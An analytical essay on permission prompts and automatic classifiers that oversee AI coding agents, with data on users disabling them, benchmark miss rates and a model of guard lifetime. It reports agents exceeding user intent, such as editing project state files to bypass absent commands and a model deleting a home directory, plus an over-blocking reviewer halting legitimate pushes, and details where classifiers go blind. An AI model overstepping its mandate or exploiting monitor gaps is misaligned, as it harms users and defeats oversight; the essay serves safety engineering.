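Many developers have already switched off permission prompts, which can stop a coding agent before it runs a command and ask the user to approve or refuse. The companies that make the agents can record how users respond, so there are figures for how often people approve prompts, exempt commands from them or turn them off altogether.

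### A guard that asks about nearly everything

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked for approval before every file write and shell command by default. These prompts appear whether the action is safe or dangerous, so their false positive rate is 100% and their precision equals the base rate of dangerous actions. If 1 in 1,000 of these actions is dangerous, 999 out of 1,000 prompts interrupt legitimate work.

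OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for permission less often because it works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands without asking. It has to ask before doing anything outside the sandbox, such as using the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative count of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 720 would have needed a person's approval, but a separate agent reviewed them instead and refused seven.

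In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer refused 90.3% of actions in which an agent went further than its user wanted. If it caught dangerous actions at about the same rate here, and all seven of its refusals were right, around eight of the 720 actions were dangerous. As a rough estimate, prompts would then have had a precision of about 1%, or less if some of the refusals were mistakes.

### What a 3% rejection rate measures

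In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

That 3% includes some safe commands that people refused because they wanted the agent to try something else, and it leaves out dangerous commands that they approved without noticing, so it isn't the prompt's precision. In a study that Anthropic published with the August figure, testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If Claude Code's users did equally badly and 1 prompted action in 1,000 was dangerous, a million prompts would include 1,000 dangerous actions, and users would refuse 136 of them. They would refuse 30,000 prompts in all, so only about 1 refusal in 220 would stop something dangerous.

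The 3% rejection rate would also fit a much higher base rate. If users refused only dangerous commands, and still caught just 13.6% of them, about 22% of prompted actions would be dangerous. The rejection rate is therefore compatible with the prompts having a precision anywhere between almost zero and 22%.

The fall in refusals from 7% to 3% in five months might mean that people had stopped reading the prompts. Alternatively, newer models might have proposed better commands, or the two figures might cover different groups of users, since Anthropic describes neither sample. Users who exempt routine commands should see fewer harmless prompts, which would tend to raise the refusal rate.

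Anthropic contrasts the 3% with the 39% of plans that users reject when Claude Code describes its intended work and asks for approval. This shows that users refuse the agent when they have a reason. The contrast is weaker evidence that they approve commands by reflex, because a plan usually contains more choices that a user might want to change than a single command does.

### Exemptions and bypass mode

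Users' settings are better evidence than approval rates that they have removed prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules were extremely broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed programs such as Python to run anything passed to them, which it considers practically the same. It doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one; otherwise, about half did.

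The August article also gives two figures without a clear date. The first is that 62% of users had either used bypass mode, which turns off permission prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. This combines people who turned the prompts off entirely with people who exempted only shell commands, so it doesn't show how many people did the former. The second is that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which is a closer measure of how often people turned the prompts off.

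Even that quarter includes some sensible uses. Anthropic recommends skipping permission checks only in isolated environments, where an agent can do little damage, but it does not report how many of these sessions ran in one. Because the figure counts sessions, a few developers who open many of them could account for much of it. If sessions without prompts run longer, they would also contain more than a quarter of all actions.

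OpenAI found similar behaviour among its own staff. Trębacz and colleagues describe users who switched to Full Access mode, where Codex runs without a sandbox, and a "sizable minority" who allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings allowed Codex to start an unrestricted copy of itself. Trębacz and colleagues attribute such choices to frustration with constant approval requests. This is plausible, but neither company has published a survey asking users for their reasons.

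The data therefore support the premise that interruptions lead people to weaken or remove a guard. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of mistaken verdicts, because the prompts users were escaping asked about every action and gave no verdict on any of them.

### How often people catch a dangerous command

Permission prompts protect users only if users read them. To test whether they do, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers who thought they were joining a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the displayed text had changed.

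The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how the two sets of decisions overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve every command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. For commands as obvious as these, a person who behaved like the testers would have added almost nothing.

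Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the idea that people stop paying attention to repeated alarms. But Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when each planted command appeared or how many testers reached 50 prompts. If testers who clicked through quickly also saw more prompts, they would make up more of the later group, which would account for some of the decline.

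Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. They had no code of their own at risk and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. A developer working on a company's production database would have more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

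The study measured only recall, so a guard that blocked every command would have scored 100%. It did not report how many safe commands the testers refused or how many auto mode would have blocked. Each tester also faced just one planted command, so the results can't show whether people become more careful after discovering a mistake. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it used the study to justify making auto mode the default.

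The study is still useful for comparing inattention with removal. If the 13.6% held in real use, prompts would stop 13.6% of dangerous actions if nobody switched them off, and about 10% if a quarter of those actions happened in bypass mode. Users who read every prompt and recognised every danger would stop all of them, so approval by habit would reduce protection far more than bypass mode would in this example.

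The earlier figure of 6.3% for manual approval comes from a comparison of flagged sessions of real work in May and June 2026. In the auto mode sessions, a model rated 2.4% as having serious unrequested harm. Unlike the testers, these users had something at stake. But they mostly chose their own mode, and their tasks may have differed too, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the classifier.

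### AmPermBench, a harder test of auto mode

Error rates were much higher in an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called AmPermBench from 128 requests that had a clear purpose but often left the limits unclear. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a computing cluster where other people's jobs had similar names. Others were to delete old branches in a code repository, restart faulty services or delete stored files. For each request, the researchers decided in advance which targets the agent was allowed to touch.

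The requests ran in isolated containers, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent and simulated versions of the usual command-line tools. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Safe, blocked | Safe, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the classifier checked | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
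| File edits it did not check | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |
| All actions | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed some actions because it does not check file edits inside the project, on the assumption that developers can review and reverse them through version control. In the benchmark, however, some project files recorded the state of jobs, services or stored data, and the agent often edited them directly when it could not find the command it expected. These edits accounted for 93 of the 253 actions and 51 of the 115 misses.

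Of the 142 dangerous actions, 91 reached the classifier (64% coverage), and it caught 27 of those (30% recall). By the earlier formula, auto mode stopped 64% × 30% = 19% of dangerous actions. Full coverage at the same recall would have raised this only to 30%, so incomplete coverage explains less than half of the problem.

The rest comes mainly from the kind of decision the benchmark requires. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands. If the agent looks up a list of jobs and tries to cancel one, the classifier cannot use the list to check who owns that job. Anthropic chose this design to keep malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages from reaching the classifier. Anthropic also found that when the classifier missed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user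 had agreed to. AmPermBench consists largely of cases where that mistake is easy to make.

Ji and colleagues accordingly describe the gap from Anthropic's figures as a difference in workload, not a contradiction. The results of several tests of auto mode show how much the choice of cases matters:

| Dangerous actions tested | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases in which an agent went too far | 52 | 17% |
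| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Commands planted in the tester study | 1,053 | 11% |
| AmPermBench | 142 | 81% |

The false positive rate varied just as widely, from 0.4% on Anthropic employees' everyday work to 19.8% in AmPermBench. Yet precision was higher in AmPermBench, at 55% compared with the 17% calculated earlier for everyday use, because more than half of the benchmark's actions were dangerous. A developer would probably still find the classifier much more annoying there, since it blocked one safe action in five instead of one in 250.

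False blocks were also more common where mistakes could do more damage. The classifier blocked 9.2% of safe actions on low-risk targets, such as development jobs, and 34.8% on high-risk ones, such as production services. Someone who maintains production systems needs the classifier's protection more than a colleague working on a test project, but could also have a stronger reason to leave auto mode.

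On these tasks, switching from auto mode to bypass mode would have made little difference overall. The agent safely completed 32.8% of the 128 tasks in auto mode and 29.7% in bypass mode, a difference of about four tasks.

Ji and colleagues' benchmark tested only one model, on artificial tasks, and ran each request only once. An AI model decided whether each action was dangerous, although a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The agent sometimes retried blocked commands, and each retry counted separately, which raised the number of false blocks. The results describe the classifier as of April 2026. Anthropic later gave it more information about repositories and unsaved work, which might help with branches but would not identify who owned a job on a cluster.

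### The Codex reviewer and ordinary pushes

A classifier's owner can also cause false blocks for many users at once. OpenAI released version 0.144.0 of Codex's command-line program on 9 July 2026. Vaughan (2026) writes in *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* that this version gave the automatic reviewer new instructions, after which it reportedly treated ordinary pushes to private repositories as attempts to steal data. Vaughan says OpenAI restored the old instructions four days later, in version 0.144.2.

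Vaughan's account appears on a personal blog, and other records confirm only parts of it. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) gives the same release date but mentions no change to the reviewer. Vaughan quotes an OpenAI release note for version 0.144.2 that refers to "rolling back a prompting regression" in the reviewer, but the quoted text doesn't mention pushes or false blocks. Vaughan also lists complaints from Codex's public issue tracker. Judging by their titles, these complaints concern a different safeguard, which looks for hacking and can hide the model's answers, so they don't show how many developers had a push blocked.

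The reported mistake is understandable, because OpenAI wants the reviewer to stop Codex from sending private data where it doesn't belong, and a push does send code to another computer. Whether that is a leak depends on who controls the destination. Anthropic's classifier now checks whether a repository is public, private or trusted before it allows a push, which should help it distinguish leaks from legitimate pushes.

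A fault like this would be harder to tolerate than occasional random errors. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that after a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by another route. The agent must either find a much safer alternative or stop and ask the user. That works well if the agent was about to delete too many files, but pushing finished work to the repository where it belongs has no obvious safer alternative. Retrying doesn't help either, because Codex interrupts the agent after three refusals in a row.

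A reviewer could block every legitimate push with little effect on its average false positive rate. If pushes made up 1 in 200 legitimate actions, blocking all of them would raise the overall rate by at most half a percentage point, but developers would be unable to finish their work without stepping in.

If Vaughan's account is right, OpenAI corrected the rule less than a week after the problem began. He does not report how many developers switched the reviewer off in the meantime, so the case is not evidence that false positives led users to disable it.

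Another problem that month shows the harm that removing controls can do. Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of reports that the model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. The model had tried to use a temporary folder in place of the user's home directory and deleted the real home directory by mistake. According to Sottiaux, this happened most often in Full Access mode, with neither the sandbox nor the automatic reviewer running. His statement doesn't connect these users with the blocked pushes. It also doesn't give the share of all sessions that used Full Access mode, so readers can't estimate from it how much the missing protection raised the risk.

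### Whether people turn off classifiers too

A permission prompt takes a moment to approve but interrupts legitimate work all day, while a false block is rarer but may take much longer to resolve. If a prompt takes five seconds and a refusal that reaches the user takes three minutes, the 720 prompts in OpenAI's example would take an hour. The automatic reviewer refused seven actions, but the agent found another way to continue after four, so only three would reach the user. Handling those would take nine minutes.

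By this reasoning, people should be much less inclined to turn off a classifier than a prompt, as long as the classifier's errors are scattered and the agent can work around them. Customers report longer uninterrupted work, and Vorwerck writes that Claude Code runs nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the previous default. OpenAI reported in April 2026 that its reviewer handled most of the internal use of Codex's desktop app, measured by text processed. Willison quotes Anthropic staff saying almost everyone at the company uses auto mode.

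This evidence that people will use such a guard comes mostly from companies that sell one. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic can report a false block to the team responsible, which may make them more patient than other users. Their employers may also expect them to keep the guard on.

Some Anthropic customers chose stricter controls when they could have chosen looser ones, contrary to the expectation that people will switch off noisy guards. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, uses auto mode for his own code but goes back to approving actions by hand when Claude Code reviews a colleague's work. Chad Kunsman of Gusto does the same when an agent has access to production systems. Both accepted more interruptions when a mistake could affect other people. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode stricter so that it would not approve messages to other people on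 his behalf. Anthropic selected these customers for publicity, so their examples don't show how common this is.

Adoption figures will become harder to interpret as auto mode becomes the default, because many users keep a product's default setting and their continued use may reflect indifference as much as satisfaction. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 extended this to every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the Pro, Max and Team plans, but it gave no new figures on how people responded to blocks.

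OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its automatic code reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms, because it expected users to bypass a system that was "slow, noisy, or cumbersome". That expectation may well be right, but a design decision based on it does not measure what users do.

The available data do not show what share of people switch off a classifier after it wrongly blocks them. The companies could find out by comparing how many users move to bypass mode in the week after a false block with how many do so in other weeks. That comparison could mislead, because people who do unusual or risky work may both get more false blocks and prefer fewer restrictions. A better method would be to randomly assign users to a stricter or more lenient version of the same classifier and count how many in each group turn it off, much as the smoke alarm trials did with two kinds of sensor.

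## Why a disabled guard looks like a working one

A developer who opens a session in bypass mode knows that nothing is checking the agent's commands. A colleague who later uses the same machine may not know, and a developer who commented out a single rule may have forgotten about it a month later. Both see only that no commands have been blocked lately. They would see the same thing if the guard were running and the agent had done nothing dangerous, or if nobody had ever installed a guard. The objection to noisy guards depends on this ambiguity, because its fourth premise is that nobody notices the loss of protection.

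### How much a silent month reveals

Suppose a working guard blocks m actions a week on average, rightly or wrongly, and that the blocks are independent of each other. If each of n actions has a small chance p of triggering a block, the chance of no blocks at all is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−np). Here np is the expected number of blocks, which over t weeks is mt. So:

chance that a working guard stays silent for t weeks = e^(−mt)

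A guard that blocks something once a month on average has a 37% chance of a silent month. A guard that is off is certain to be silent. If s is the suspicion, before the silence, that the guard is off, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(off | silence) = s / (s + (1 − s) × e^(−mt))

A silent month raises an initial 10% suspicion that the guard is off to only about 23%, so the guard is still more than three times as likely to be on as off. The suspicion reaches 50% after about 2.2 silent months and 95% after about 5.1.

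The block rate m depends on precision:

m = actions checked per week × base rate × recall / precision

If recall and the base rate stay the same, a guard with twice the precision produces half as many blocks, so a period without blocks must last twice as long to be equally strong evidence that the guard is disabled. The next table uses the error rates Anthropic published for auto mode's classifier and assumes 200 checked actions per working day, with 1 in 1,000 dangerous. The last row is a hypothetical classifier that catches as many dangerous actions as the two stages together but makes no false blocks.

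| Guard | Precision | Blocks per working day | Chance of a silent day if it works | Silence that raises suspicion from 10% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 1% | 17 | Practically zero | About 60 actions |
| Both stages | 17% | 1 | 38% | 5 working days |
| Same recall, no false blocks | 100% | 0.17 | 85% | 31 working days |

If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, the guard in the last row would have to stay silent for about 310 working days, well over a year.

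False blocks therefore also happen to show that the guard is running, which makes the first and fourth premises of the objection hard to reconcile. If a guard annoys people enough that they remove it, its absence would normally be obvious. Its loss can go unnoticed only if the people who know its usual rate of blocks have stopped paying attention or are content with the lack of blocks.

Real blocks tend to come in clusters, so a working guard goes long periods without blocking anything more often than the formula predicts. This makes a long silence even weaker evidence that the guard has been disabled.

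A guard that fails only some of the time is even harder to catch. *A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* describes a hook that searched commits for credentials and confidential text. The hook got its search patterns from a helper program, which needed a component that was missing from some of the three Python installations on the author's machine. When the helper failed, the hook received an empty list of patterns and let the commit through. In everyday sessions it worked. The essay doesn't say how many sessions went unprotected, but suppose it was one in five. A hook that would normally block ten commits a month would then block eight, and that drop would be hard to tell from chance, which moves such a count by about three from month to month. The hook did print a message about the missing component, but nobody noticed it because the commit succeeded.

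### Korean Air flight 801

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 crashed into Nimitz Hill, about three miles from the airport on Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Guam's air traffic controllers had a minimum safe altitude warning system, designed to alert them by sight and sound when an aircraft flew too low or was about to. It gave no alert for flight 801 because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had suppressed its warnings across almost all of the area it covered.

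When the FAA installed the system at Guam in 1990, it covered a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. In 1993 FAA technicians developed a version that suppressed all alerts within 54 nautical miles, a change the Guam facility had submitted as a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings. The new version went into use in February 1995 and left alerts active only in a ring one nautical mile wide, far from the runway and covering 3.6% of the original area. The software was still installed and running, so checking for either of those things would have found nothing wrong.

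The FAA had several opportunities to restore the warnings:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1995 | FAA evaluators noted the inhibition as an "informational" item, which required no action |
| January 1996 | The FAA reported that it had finished reviewing the system's settings at 190 facilities, including Guam |
| April 1996 | Guam received new software with the same inhibition |
| April 1997 | A second evaluation did not mention the inhibition |
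| 23 August 1997 | The FAA restored the full system, 17 days after the crash |

Staff at Guam had asked for the change and evaluators had recorded it, but nobody was responsible for reversing it. FAA rules called for a brief written report whenever a facility temporarily inhibited these warnings. After the crash, the FAA could not give specific reasons for the change.

The lack of alarms was also a clear sign that the system was off. Even after the FAA adjusted the restored system to reduce false alerts, it produced about 18 nuisance alarms a day. If those came at random, the chance of a day without one would be about 1 in 66 million. Anyone who expected the system to work could have discovered the problem within a day or so, but it had been inhibited for thirty months.

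*Safety Recommendation* (2000), a letter to the FAA from the NTSB, which investigates US air accidents, gives the accident's probable cause as the captain's failure to brief and fly the approach properly and the crew's failure to monitor him. It lists the FAA's "intentional inhibition" of the warning system and poor management of it as contributing factors. The FAA's summary, *Boeing 747-300*, attributes the inhibition to "reliability concerns".

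A simulation showed that the system, if it had not been inhibited, would have alerted controllers with a sound and a visual warning about 64 seconds before impact. That might have been enough time to warn the crew, though it isn't certain that anyone would have done so. A different radar display did show a visual warning about six seconds before the crash, but the controller missed it because he had stopped monitoring the flight.

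### Deepwater Horizon and Target

The evidence about the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon is more disputed. The rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 workers. Claims Journal (2010) reported that Mike Williams, its chief electronics technician, told a federal panel that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited" because managers did not want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. PBS's *Oil rig alarm system was disabled before explosion, technician says* reports his testimony that the alarm had been inhibited for a year. Fox News' *Rig worker* adds that the alarm did not go off in the emergency and that workers had to use the loudspeakers.

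Transocean, which owned the rig and employed Williams, responded with statements from crew members who had heard alarms. It also released part of an inspection report from that April, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. The inspectors had found no gas detectors faulty or inhibited except those being serviced.

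Both accounts could be true. A gas detector can work while its link to the general alarm is off. gCaptain's *Critical Alarms*, a maritime trade press article, explains that inhibiting an alarm on this type of system stopped the automatic responses, but the alarm still sounded for the bridge watch. The article also disputes the motive Williams gave, arguing that the rig did not need automatic responses because people were monitoring the alarms in several places.

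Williams said he had reported the setting to his supervisors, who told him that their orders were to leave it. By his account, then, they knew about the loss, but the people asleep in their cabins, who depended most on the alarm, may well not have known. The fourth premise still holds if some people know a guard is off, as long as none of them will restore it.

In 2013, thieves took about 40 million payment card numbers from the US retailer Target. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses, says that Target's FireEye software reportedly raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed the program that would carry the data out. FireEye could also have deleted that program automatically, but Target had not allowed it to. According to MPR News' *How Target blew the data breach*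 (2014), which relays a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, two people who audited FireEye's performance said that Target's security team had turned automatic deletion off.

Nobody has established whether false positives led the team to turn the feature off, and the Senate report gives no reason. Two outside experts told Reuters that the vast majority of FireEye's customers turned it off because it was known for wrongly flagging data as malware, which could halt a company's email and web traffic. *Target ignored its own warning system* (2014) repeats their comments. Target may have had the same reason. The Senate report also raises the possibility that staff took the alerts for false positives.

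Target's guard could still detect threats, but it could no longer stop them by itself. A monthly count of detections would have made it look healthy. Only a record of what happened after each detection would have revealed the problem.

### Whether a disabled guard is worse than none

Rentier Digital argues that a disabled hook is worse than no hook, which assumes that people take less care when they think a guard is running. NHIMG's *What breaks when an analysis hook fails open in an AI-assisted development* similarly claims that a hook that fails open creates "a false sense of coverage", but provides no data. The idea fits Meyer's account of reliance, in which people stop looking for a danger while its warning is quiet. Testing it would require comparing people who wrongly believe they have a guard with people who know they have none.

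The accidents don't provide that comparison. The controller at Guam stopped watching flight 801, but the NTSB does not attribute this to trust in the warning system, and his own facility had asked for the system to be inhibited.

Wrongly believing that a guard is on can let through, at most, the share of dangerous actions that people would have caught had they known it was off. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a developer who knew there was no guard did equally well, and one who trusted a disabled guard caught none, the false belief would let through another 13.6% of dangerous actions. That is much less than the 83% that the two-stage classifier would have stopped. The limit is higher for someone who would otherwise read every command carefully.

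False confidence in a guard could do more damage by changing what people attempt. Suppose a developer without a guard keeps the agent away from production systems, faces 10 dangerous actions a year, and catches one or two of them. If they believe a guard is working, they give the agent more access and face 40. If the guard is actually off and they no longer check, all 40 go through. These numbers are invented, but the effect is plausible because some of Anthropic's customers adjust their supervision to the risk.

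The evidence for organisations is a little better. Guam officially had a warning system, so the FAA could count it among the facilities its review had covered. An airport with no such system would have been an obvious gap. At Aspen in Colorado, the FAA had taken the same kind of system out of service because mountainous terrain caused so many false alerts. It said it had notified pilots, so those flying there could allow for the missing protection. A guard that is openly switched off is therefore much closer to having no guard than one people wrongly believe is on.

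### How to detect the loss

Waiting for a guard to block something is a slow way to find out whether it works. A liveness check tests directly that the guard is installed, running and still able to block. The simplest kind is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals so that another system can raise an alarm if it stops. A heartbeat reveals a crash within minutes. But it would have missed the change made by the developer who commented out the check against forced pushes, because the hook still ran before every command and would have kept sending the signal.

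A test can detect that fault by sending the guard an action that it must block but that does no damage if it gets through, such as a push to an empty practice repository. Suppose a working guard blocks the test action 99 times out of 100. If the action gets through, a 10% suspicion that the guard is off rises to about 92%, compared with 23% after a silent month. With a daily test, somebody can find out about a complete failure within a day.

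A test of a guard has to use the same route as a real action. After the Guam crash, an FAA survey at ten control towers found that staff knew they had to check the sound of the altitude alarm regularly, but technicians gave differing answers about how to do the check if someone had inhibited the system. Checking the loudspeaker doesn't show whether a low aircraft would set off the alarm. The survey also found two facilities where staff had entered warning altitudes hundreds of feet too low. Simulating an aircraft just below the correct warning altitude would have exposed both an inhibited system and a wrongly entered altitude.

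*A Warning That Doesn't Block Is a Bug* describes how its author rebuilt the failed commit hook with such checks. The helper program must now send an explicit success marker along with the patterns, and the hook blocks the commit if the marker is missing. A separate "doctor" command checks that the settings are valid, that Git is calling the hook and that the installed copy matches its source. It runs at installation, at the start of each working day and on every new machine before the first commit. The author also tested the hook with real commits that it should block, and recommends breaking a guard on purpose to confirm that work stops. This is one developer's account of one setup, and it gives no figures on how many failures the checks have caught.

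Each method has gaps that another can fill:

| Method | Guard has crashed | Guard runs but a rule is off | Guard was never installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | Detects it | Misses it | Misses it, unless a list says which machines should report |
| Test event | Detects it | Detects it if the test uses that rule | Detects it if the test runs on that machine |
| Inventory of installed guards | Misses it, unless the inventory records whether each guard is running | Misses it | Detects it |
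| Log of overrides | Misses it | Detects it if the change went through a logged switch | Misses it |
| Coverage report | Detects it | Misses it if the guard still counts the action as checked | Detects it if the total includes that machine |

A log of overrides records who turned something off, when and why, which the FAA could not reconstruct for Guam. It only helps if someone reviews the entries and each override has an end date. An evaluator's note that nobody has to follow up, like the one from July 1995, can sit in the files for years.

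A count of blocks is easy to misread without coverage figures. If a company with 50 developers records 100 blocks one month and 60 the next, developers may have become more careful, or 20 of them may have switched their guards off. The second explanation is much more likely if coverage also fell from 100% to 60%. NHIMG recommends recording whether each check passed, failed or was not assessed. A log of failures alone would not show which actions the guard never examined.

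These methods also work only if the results reach someone who will act on them. According to Williams, a report that the alarm on the Deepwater Horizon was off went to people who had already decided to leave it off. A developer who has disabled a hook to meet a deadline is a poor choice as the sole recipient of its daily test result.

### What two standards require

Companies that handle payment cards have to follow the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024). The main text of Requirement 10.7 in version 4.0.1, as reproduced by WithPCI, reads: "Failures of critical security control systems are detected, reported, and responded to promptly."

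Requirement 10.7.2 names ten kinds of system, according to WithPCI, and adds that the list is not complete:

- network security controls
- intrusion detection and prevention
- change detection
- anti-malware software
- physical access controls
- logical access controls, such as logins
- audit logging
- controls that separate parts of a network, if the company uses them
- mechanisms for reviewing audit logs
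- automated security testing tools, if the company uses them

The last two are not in the older list for service providers, which The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 10.7.1* summarises. Requirement 10.7.3 covers the response to a failure, which includes preventing the failure from recurring. WithPCI notes that this requirement applied only to service providers until 31 March 2025 and now applies to every company the standard covers. According to AWS's *PCI DSS Security Maturity Model*, assessors check compliance by confirming that a failure generates an alert and looking for records of its cause, duration and repair.

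The wording has important gaps for guards that developers remove. It sets no time limit beyond "promptly" and leaves unclear whether a control that someone turns off on purpose has failed. It requires companies to detect failures, but not to run a regular test event or measure what share of relevant actions a control checks. A commit scanner might count as an automated security testing tool, but a company could decide that a hook on one developer's laptop is not a critical system.

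Target was certified under an earlier version of the standard in September 2013, two months before the breach. Requirement 10.7 might not have helped even if it had applied then, because FireEye was still running and sending alerts, and the security team had deliberately turned off only its ability to delete malware.

NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security and privacy controls, comes closer to requiring a liveness check. Under control SI-6, an organisation must verify that chosen security and privacy functions work correctly. It chooses whether to do this at set intervals, on command, or at moments such as startup. If a verification fails, it must alert named staff, then shut the system down, restart it or take another action it has chosen in advance.

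An SI-6 verification should detect a deliberately disabled guard as readily as a crashed one, because either would fail the test. But the organisation chooses which functions to verify and how often, so it can leave out the developers' hooks or test them once a year. Unlike the payment card standard, SI-6 doesn't require a record of how long a function was off, and neither one requires anyone to report coverage alongside the number of blocks.

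## Whether precision is a precondition for keeping a guard on

A simple model can quantify the objection to noisy guards. It shows when a less sensitive guard protects people better because they leave it on longer, and which assumptions that result requires.

### A model of how long a guard lasts

Suppose a guard checks N actions a day, nearly all of them legitimate, and its false positive rate is f. It then makes about N × f false blocks a day. If each false block has a chance q of making the user remove the guard, the user removes it after 1/q false blocks on average, so its expected lifetime in days is:

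T = 1 / (N × f × q)

If the guard then stays off for R days before somebody restores it, it runs for a share T / (T + R) of the time. That share is its coverage, so:

share of dangerous actions stopped = recall × T / (T + R)

Anthropic's error rates for auto mode's classifier allow a comparison between a noisy guard and a quiet one. The noisy guard is the fast filter alone, with 8.5% false positives and 93.4% recall. It is hypothetical, because Claude Code never runs the filter alone. The quiet guard is both stages together, with 0.4% false positives and 83% recall. With 200 checked actions per working day and q at 1%, the filter makes 17 false blocks a day and lasts about six days, while the two stages together make 0.8 false blocks a day and last 125 days. The values of q and R in this table are assumptions.

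| Chance that a false block leads to removal (q) | Working days off after each removal (R) | Dangerous actions stopped, filter alone | Dangerous actions stopped, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 6% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 37% | 77% |
| 1% | 1 | 80% | 82% |
| 0 | Any | 93% | 83% |

The objection is strongest in the top row, where the guard with lower recall stops eight times as many dangerous actions as the noisier guard. The noisier guard stops more only in the bottom row, where nobody ever removes it.

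The formula also has a shorter form:

share of dangerous actions stopped = recall / (1 + N × f × q × R)

q × R is the average number of days of protection lost per false block, which is 0.9 in the top row. The filter beats the two stages only if that loss is less than about 0.008 days, or four minutes of an eight-hour day. If a removed guard stays off for 90 days, that requires fewer than 1 in about 11,600 false blocks to lead to removal.

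The row with R at one day makes the filter look better than it is. Somebody would have to switch it back on about 32 times in a year of 220 working days, and the model assumes that the developer is just as patient each time. With both stages, this would happen once or twice a year.

The model does not include precision. If 1 action in 10 were dangerous, the filter's precision would be 55%, so most of its blocks would be right. It would still make about 15 false blocks a day and last less than a week. At the same q, a smoke alarm that sounds once a year with a precision close to zero would last about a century. Precision above one half is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a guard to stay on.

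The model also estimates how much protection is lost by failing closed when the guard itself breaks. Suppose the two-stage classifier can't complete 1% of its checks and blocks those actions too. False blocks rise from 0.8 to 2.8 a day, and the share of dangerous actions stopped falls from 48% to about 24%. If it let those actions through instead, the share would stay at about 48%. This assumes that failures are random and that people react to an outage as they would to a bad rule, although a hundred blocks from one crash may annoy them less than a hundred separate mistakes.

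### How far to trust q and R

Nobody has measured q for a coding agent's guard, and the 1% used here could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. q also depends on how a false block affects the user. Anthropic reports that in auto mode a false block usually leads to a single retry by the agent, and the user may never notice. In OpenAI's published count of Codex refusals, only three out of seven reached the user. If the same share of false blocks reached the user, and only those could provoke removal, the two-stage classifier would last 292 days instead of 125 and would stop 63% of dangerous actions.

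When Claude Code runs without a user interface, nobody can approve actions, so three blocks in a row end the run. A developer whose overnight job ended this way may be far more inclined to remove the guard than one whose agent was delayed by ten seconds.

A single value of q also hides differences between people. If half of all developers never removed a guard and the other half removed it after 2% of false blocks, the average would still be 1%. But the filter would stop 48% of dangerous actions across the whole group instead of 6%, because half the developers would always keep it running. The two stages would stop 59%, so the quieter guard still does better, but by a much smaller margin. The smoke alarm trials fit this picture better than a uniform q, since most households kept even the noisier alarm.

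In the model, q is also the same for the hundredth false block as for the first. People may lose patience as mistakes pile up, which would raise q over time, or they may learn which blocks to expect and mind them less. Mackie (2023) reports in *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations*, a briefing on public warnings, that people who understand why a false alarm happened usually respond just as well to the next warning. The briefing distinguishes repeated false alarms from a single one, noting that warnings about hazards with a high share of false alarms prompt less action over time. Explaining a false block may therefore lower q without making it zero.

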